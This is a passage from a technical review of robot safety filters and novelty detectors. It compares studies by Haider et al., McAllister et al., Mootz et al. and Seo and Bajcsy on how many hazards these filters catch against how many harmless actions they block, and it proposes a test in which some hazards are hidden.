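Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, measured how often a detector's alarm comes early enough to prevent an accident. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 runs. They then changed the box in five ways the arm had never encountered and recorded 100 runs with each change. They counted a run as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

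The study tested three detectors. One measured how far each state was from the nearest recorded state, one predicted the next few states from the previous ones, and one predicted the next state from the current state and action. All three did well by the usual standard, with an average AUC of about 0.90, but that standard measures only whether a detector can tell the changed runs from ordinary ones.

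Haider and colleagues then replayed every dangerous run and made the arm hold still from earlier and earlier steps until the box no longer fell. This gave them the last moment at which an alarm could have helped, on average between 10 and 20 steps before the fall. These are the results for the third detector, which did best on average:

| Change | Dangerous runs in 100 | Dangerous runs with an alarm in time | Harmless runs with an alarm |
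|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 29% | 100% |
| Average | | 65% | 81% |

The alarms in the last column correctly indicated that the box was unfamiliar, but they did not distinguish dangerous novelty from harmless novelty. For example, the arm moved the sphere to the target in 56 of 100 runs, yet the detector raised an alarm in almost every run, whether or not the sphere fell.

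Two details of the scoring make the detectors look worse than they are, though neither explains a rate of 98 or 100 per cent. First, an alarm in a dangerous run counts only if it is early enough, while an alarm at any time in a harmless run counts against the detector. Second, the researchers set the threshold so that 1 per cent of familiar steps exceed it. If a run had 50 independent steps, that threshold alone would cause a false alarm in about 40 per cent of runs.

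The figure for the moving box is low partly because of how the robot responded to the alarm. Holding still prevented only 27 of the 68 falls, however early it began, because the box kept moving. A better backup policy might have prevented more, so the share of accidents a detector can help avoid depends on what the robot does after the alarm.

Haider and colleagues conclude that novelty detection is very sensitive but not very specific, and that it doesn't indicate whether an unfamiliar situation is a threat. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for robots that carry out many different instructions, raises a similar objection to counting every unseen scenario as a failure. Such robots often get new tasks, so the rule would stop them much of the time. SAFE's detector instead learns from both successful and failed runs.

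### Ignoring novelty that does not matter

If a robot has trained only in buildings with white ceilings, a black ceiling is new to it but doesn't affect whether it will hit a wall. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to argue that a robot should react to novelty only when it changes the predictions its task depends on.

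Their system redraws each new camera image several times in the style of the training images. A network trained only on white ceilings will draw a white one. An ensemble then predicts the time to a collision from each redrawn picture. If the predictions agree, the novelty makes no difference and the car drives on. If an unfamiliar object could be either a shadow or a box, the redrawn pictures differ and so do the predictions. The car asks for help when

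mean predicted time − β × standard deviation < 2 seconds

where β sets how cautious it is.

The researchers trained the system on 53,018 short movements of a small remote-controlled car in one building and tested it on 29,138 recorded in another. They assumed that a person who was asked would always prevent the crash. The table gives the share of crashes avoided when the car drove by itself for 50 or 90 per cent of the time:

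| Rule for asking | 50% of the time alone | 90% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty score only | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| One collision predictor | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| One collision predictor plus novelty score | 81.3% | 7.6% |
| Ensemble of collision predictors | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble with redrawn images | 91.4% | 64.0% |

The novelty score did worse than chance, since a car that asked for help at random half the time would avoid about half of its crashes. Adding the score to a working collision predictor also made the predictor worse. The new building differed mainly in its floors, walls, ceilings and corridor widths, and the score apparently reacted to things that had little to do with crashes.

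Redrawing the images, the method's main idea, added only about two points at 50 per cent and lost one point at 90 per cent. Most of the improvement over the novelty score came from predicting collisions at all, and some came from using an ensemble. These results come from a building where much of the novelty was harmless. In a simulation with traffic cones the car had never seen, the car's uncertainty did rise when a cone came into view.

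Redrawing an image could also remove the danger from it. McAllister and colleagues describe a car that mistakes a foreign stop sign for one that means "go". They redraw each image several times so that at least some versions will show the worse possibility, but this helps only if the training images contain something that resembles the hazard. If a warehouse robot was trained only on level floors, every redrawn image of the ramp may show a level floor, and every prediction will be that the ramp is safe.

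*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a system that checks for failures in two steps. A detector flags anything unusual in a robot's camera images, and a vision-language model (a model that interprets both pictures and text) then uses its broader knowledge to decide whether it is a failure. For example, a spilled cup is a failure, but a person walking past in the background is harmless. The second step reduced false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures. It also identifies failures only after they happen, which is too late to keep a robot from tipping over on a ramp.

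### When safe and unsafe states look alike

If a filter receives the same numbers for two situations, no threshold can separate them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian) measures how many harmless actions the filter blocks as a result.

They take recorded actions, label each one safe or unsafe by its outcome, and sort them into cells, so that each cell holds similar actions in similar latent states. They then define the overlap:

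D₀ = safe actions in cells that also contain an unsafe action ÷ all safe actions

Suppose the warehouse robot has 1,000 safe actions and 3 unsafe ones on record. All 3 unsafe actions and 600 of the safe ones are in the same cell, driving forward on grey surfaces. The overlap is therefore 600/1,000, or 60 per cent.

The paper proves a lower bound on the share of safe actions that a filter must refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe actions. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains a recorded unsafe action, along with all the safe actions in those cells. The bound is the share of safe actions that fall in those cells, and it can't be improved because a filter that refuses only those cells reaches it.

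The bound depends on how finely the researchers group the latent states. For one encoder, the overlap fell from about 53 per cent with 50 groups to 37 per cent with 200. A trained filter can also make different decisions within a group, so it may refuse less often than the overlap suggests. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing encoders than for predicting how often a particular filter will refuse.

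Mootz and colleagues compared three filters in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal and a block stands in a different place each time. The block appears only in the camera image. The first filter used the latent state of the planner's own world model, the second used a world model also trained on the safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. The researchers calibrated all three to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

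The overlap was at least 94 per cent for the first two filters and about 45 per cent for the third, which used a separate encoder. The first two refused 30 and 32 per cent of the safe actions, and the third refused 16 per cent. To find out why, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state refused the push in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in the other 116. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had discarded it. The third filter distinguished the two scenes in 86 per cent of the pairs.

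The difference also showed when the planner ran with each filter:

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Runs ending at a wall | Runs ending at the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| True state, from the simulator | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

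The first two columns count only runs in which the ball could reach the goal. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as without a filter and hit far fewer obstacles, but it touched walls more often than with the other filters.

Both filters had an overall miss rate of 2 per cent, but their miss rates differed by kind of hazard. The filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15 per cent of the actions that were unsafe only because of the block, compared with 3 per cent for the filter on the separate encoder. The latent-state filter still met its overall target because most hazards were walls. An overall guarantee can therefore leave one kind of hazard largely uncovered, and there is no guarantee for hazards missing from the calibration data.

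Novelty signals block many more safe actions when engineers set them to miss fewer unsafe ones. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the permitted miss rate from 2 to 0.2 per cent, the share of safe actions blocked rose from 16 to 28 per cent with the separate encoder and from 30 to 67 per cent with the planner's latent state. The test used only one maze and one world model, and its unsafe actions were of kinds that also occurred in training.

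### Limiting the worst case to plausible outcomes

A filter that plans for the worst case also blocks too many actions if it accounts for outcomes that can't happen. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this with LUCID, a method for situations where the same action can turn out differently for reasons the robot can't see. In one task, the robot serves a fried egg from a spatula, and the egg may slide or flip depending on how much oil is underneath.

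LUCID trains a second network to act as an opponent. The robot's policy chooses an action, and the opponent changes the world model's prediction to make the outcome as bad as possible:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of min over allowed changes of E[V(z′)] }

As in UNISafe, ℓ(z) is the known safety margin and V is the worst margin on the best available route. The inner minimum is new. The opponent's prediction must stay close to the world model's own, as measured by the difference between their probability distributions, and the resulting state must look like the training data. Seo and Bajcsy set both limits with conformal prediction on held-out runs. Training only penalizes the opponent for exceeding these limits, so it can still do so occasionally.

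In a simulation where random pushes moved a car off course, the researchers could calculate which states were truly unsafe in the worst case. This let them measure both kinds of error:

| What the filter plans for | Safe states refused | Unsafe states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The average outcome | 0% | 34% |
| The worst case, with half the calibrated distance | 0.1% | 27% |
| The worst case, with both calibrated limits (LUCID) | 2.3% | 6.6% |
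| The worst case, with twice the calibrated distance | 73% | 0.7% |
| The worst case, without the familiarity limit | 76% | 0% |

In the earlier example of a day with 10 hazards in 10,000 states, LUCID's error rates imply that it would stop nine hazards and refuse about 230 harmless states. Without the familiarity limit, the filter would stop all ten hazards but refuse nearly 7,600 harmless states. The error rates also change sharply with the allowed distance, so a designer who guessed that distance could easily end up with a filter that refuses most safe states.

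Seo and Bajcsy then tested a simulated arm that tilts one block so that a second slides onto a third, with friction and weight varying between runs. Without a filter, one policy succeeded in 44 per cent of runs and failed in 54 per cent. With LUCID, it succeeded in 73 per cent and failed in 19 per cent. Without the familiarity limit, it succeeded in 0 per cent and still failed in 43 per cent. The extra pessimism did little to improve safety, probably because a filter that predicts disaster for every action provides no good basis for choosing between them.

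LUCID did less well in another test, in which the researchers replayed 100 successful human-guided runs under 20 combinations of friction, weight and bounciness. The filter cut failures from 47 to 11 per cent, but success rose only from 33 to 34 per cent because most of the prevented failures became unfinished runs.

On the real arm with the egg, LUCID cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent. In a separate test, a policy proposed eight movements at a time and the robot took the one with the best predicted worst case. Successes rose from 7 to 14 out of 20 runs.

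LUCID's familiarity limit reduces needless refusals by leaving unfamiliar outcomes out of the worst case. UNISafe treats such outcomes as failures, LUCID as implausible. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that their opponent can't find outcomes the world model has never learned to represent. If a robot has only slid a little on level floors, LUCID can prepare it for the worst slide of that kind but may not account for tipping over on a ramp. Its low error rates therefore apply to known kinds of trouble whose severity is uncertain.

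### A test with hidden hazards

Researchers would have to hide some hazards from a filter to settle whether it can separate dangerous novelty from harmless novelty. They would remove every example of one kind of hazard, such as ramps or wet floors, from the data used for training, calibration and choosing thresholds. They would do the same with some harmless novelties, such as a new floor colour or a wider aisle. They would then expose the robot to both and report how many hidden hazards led to a failure and how many harmless actions the filter blocked.

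Each experiment covers part of this. Haider and colleagues used changes that were new to the detectors and sometimes harmless, but they scored alarms and did not let a filter control the arm. Cao and Bansal's tomato test counted both rescued and preserved throws, but it used replays in which a stall could not occur. UNISafe's first car test left the hazard out of the training data but included no harmless novelty. The error rates for LUCID and the three encoders are for types of hazard already in the training data.

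The filter should also control the robot during the test, so that stalls and late alarms affect the result. Researchers should count unfinished runs separately, because counting them as successes makes a filter that freezes the robot look excellent, while counting them as failures treats a stalled arm as being as bad as a broken vase.

The complaint that caution is too restrictive would be much weaker if some filter stopped nearly all the hidden hazards and let nearly all the harmless novelties through. But if every filter that caught the hazards also blocked most of the harmless novelties, as Haider and colleagues' detectors did with the large box and the sphere, a novelty score would be little better than a fixed pessimistic default for new states.

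Such a test needs more trials than most of these studies ran. By the same calculation as for the robot's clean drives, a filter would have to stop 59 hidden hazards in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent. To show that it blocks fewer than one harmless action in 1,000, it would have to allow about 3,000 in a row. Both figures hold only if the trials resemble the hazards and novelties the robot will later meet. Fifty-nine trials on one wet ramp would show little about how the filter handles a loose floor joint, so the test would need many kinds of hidden hazard.
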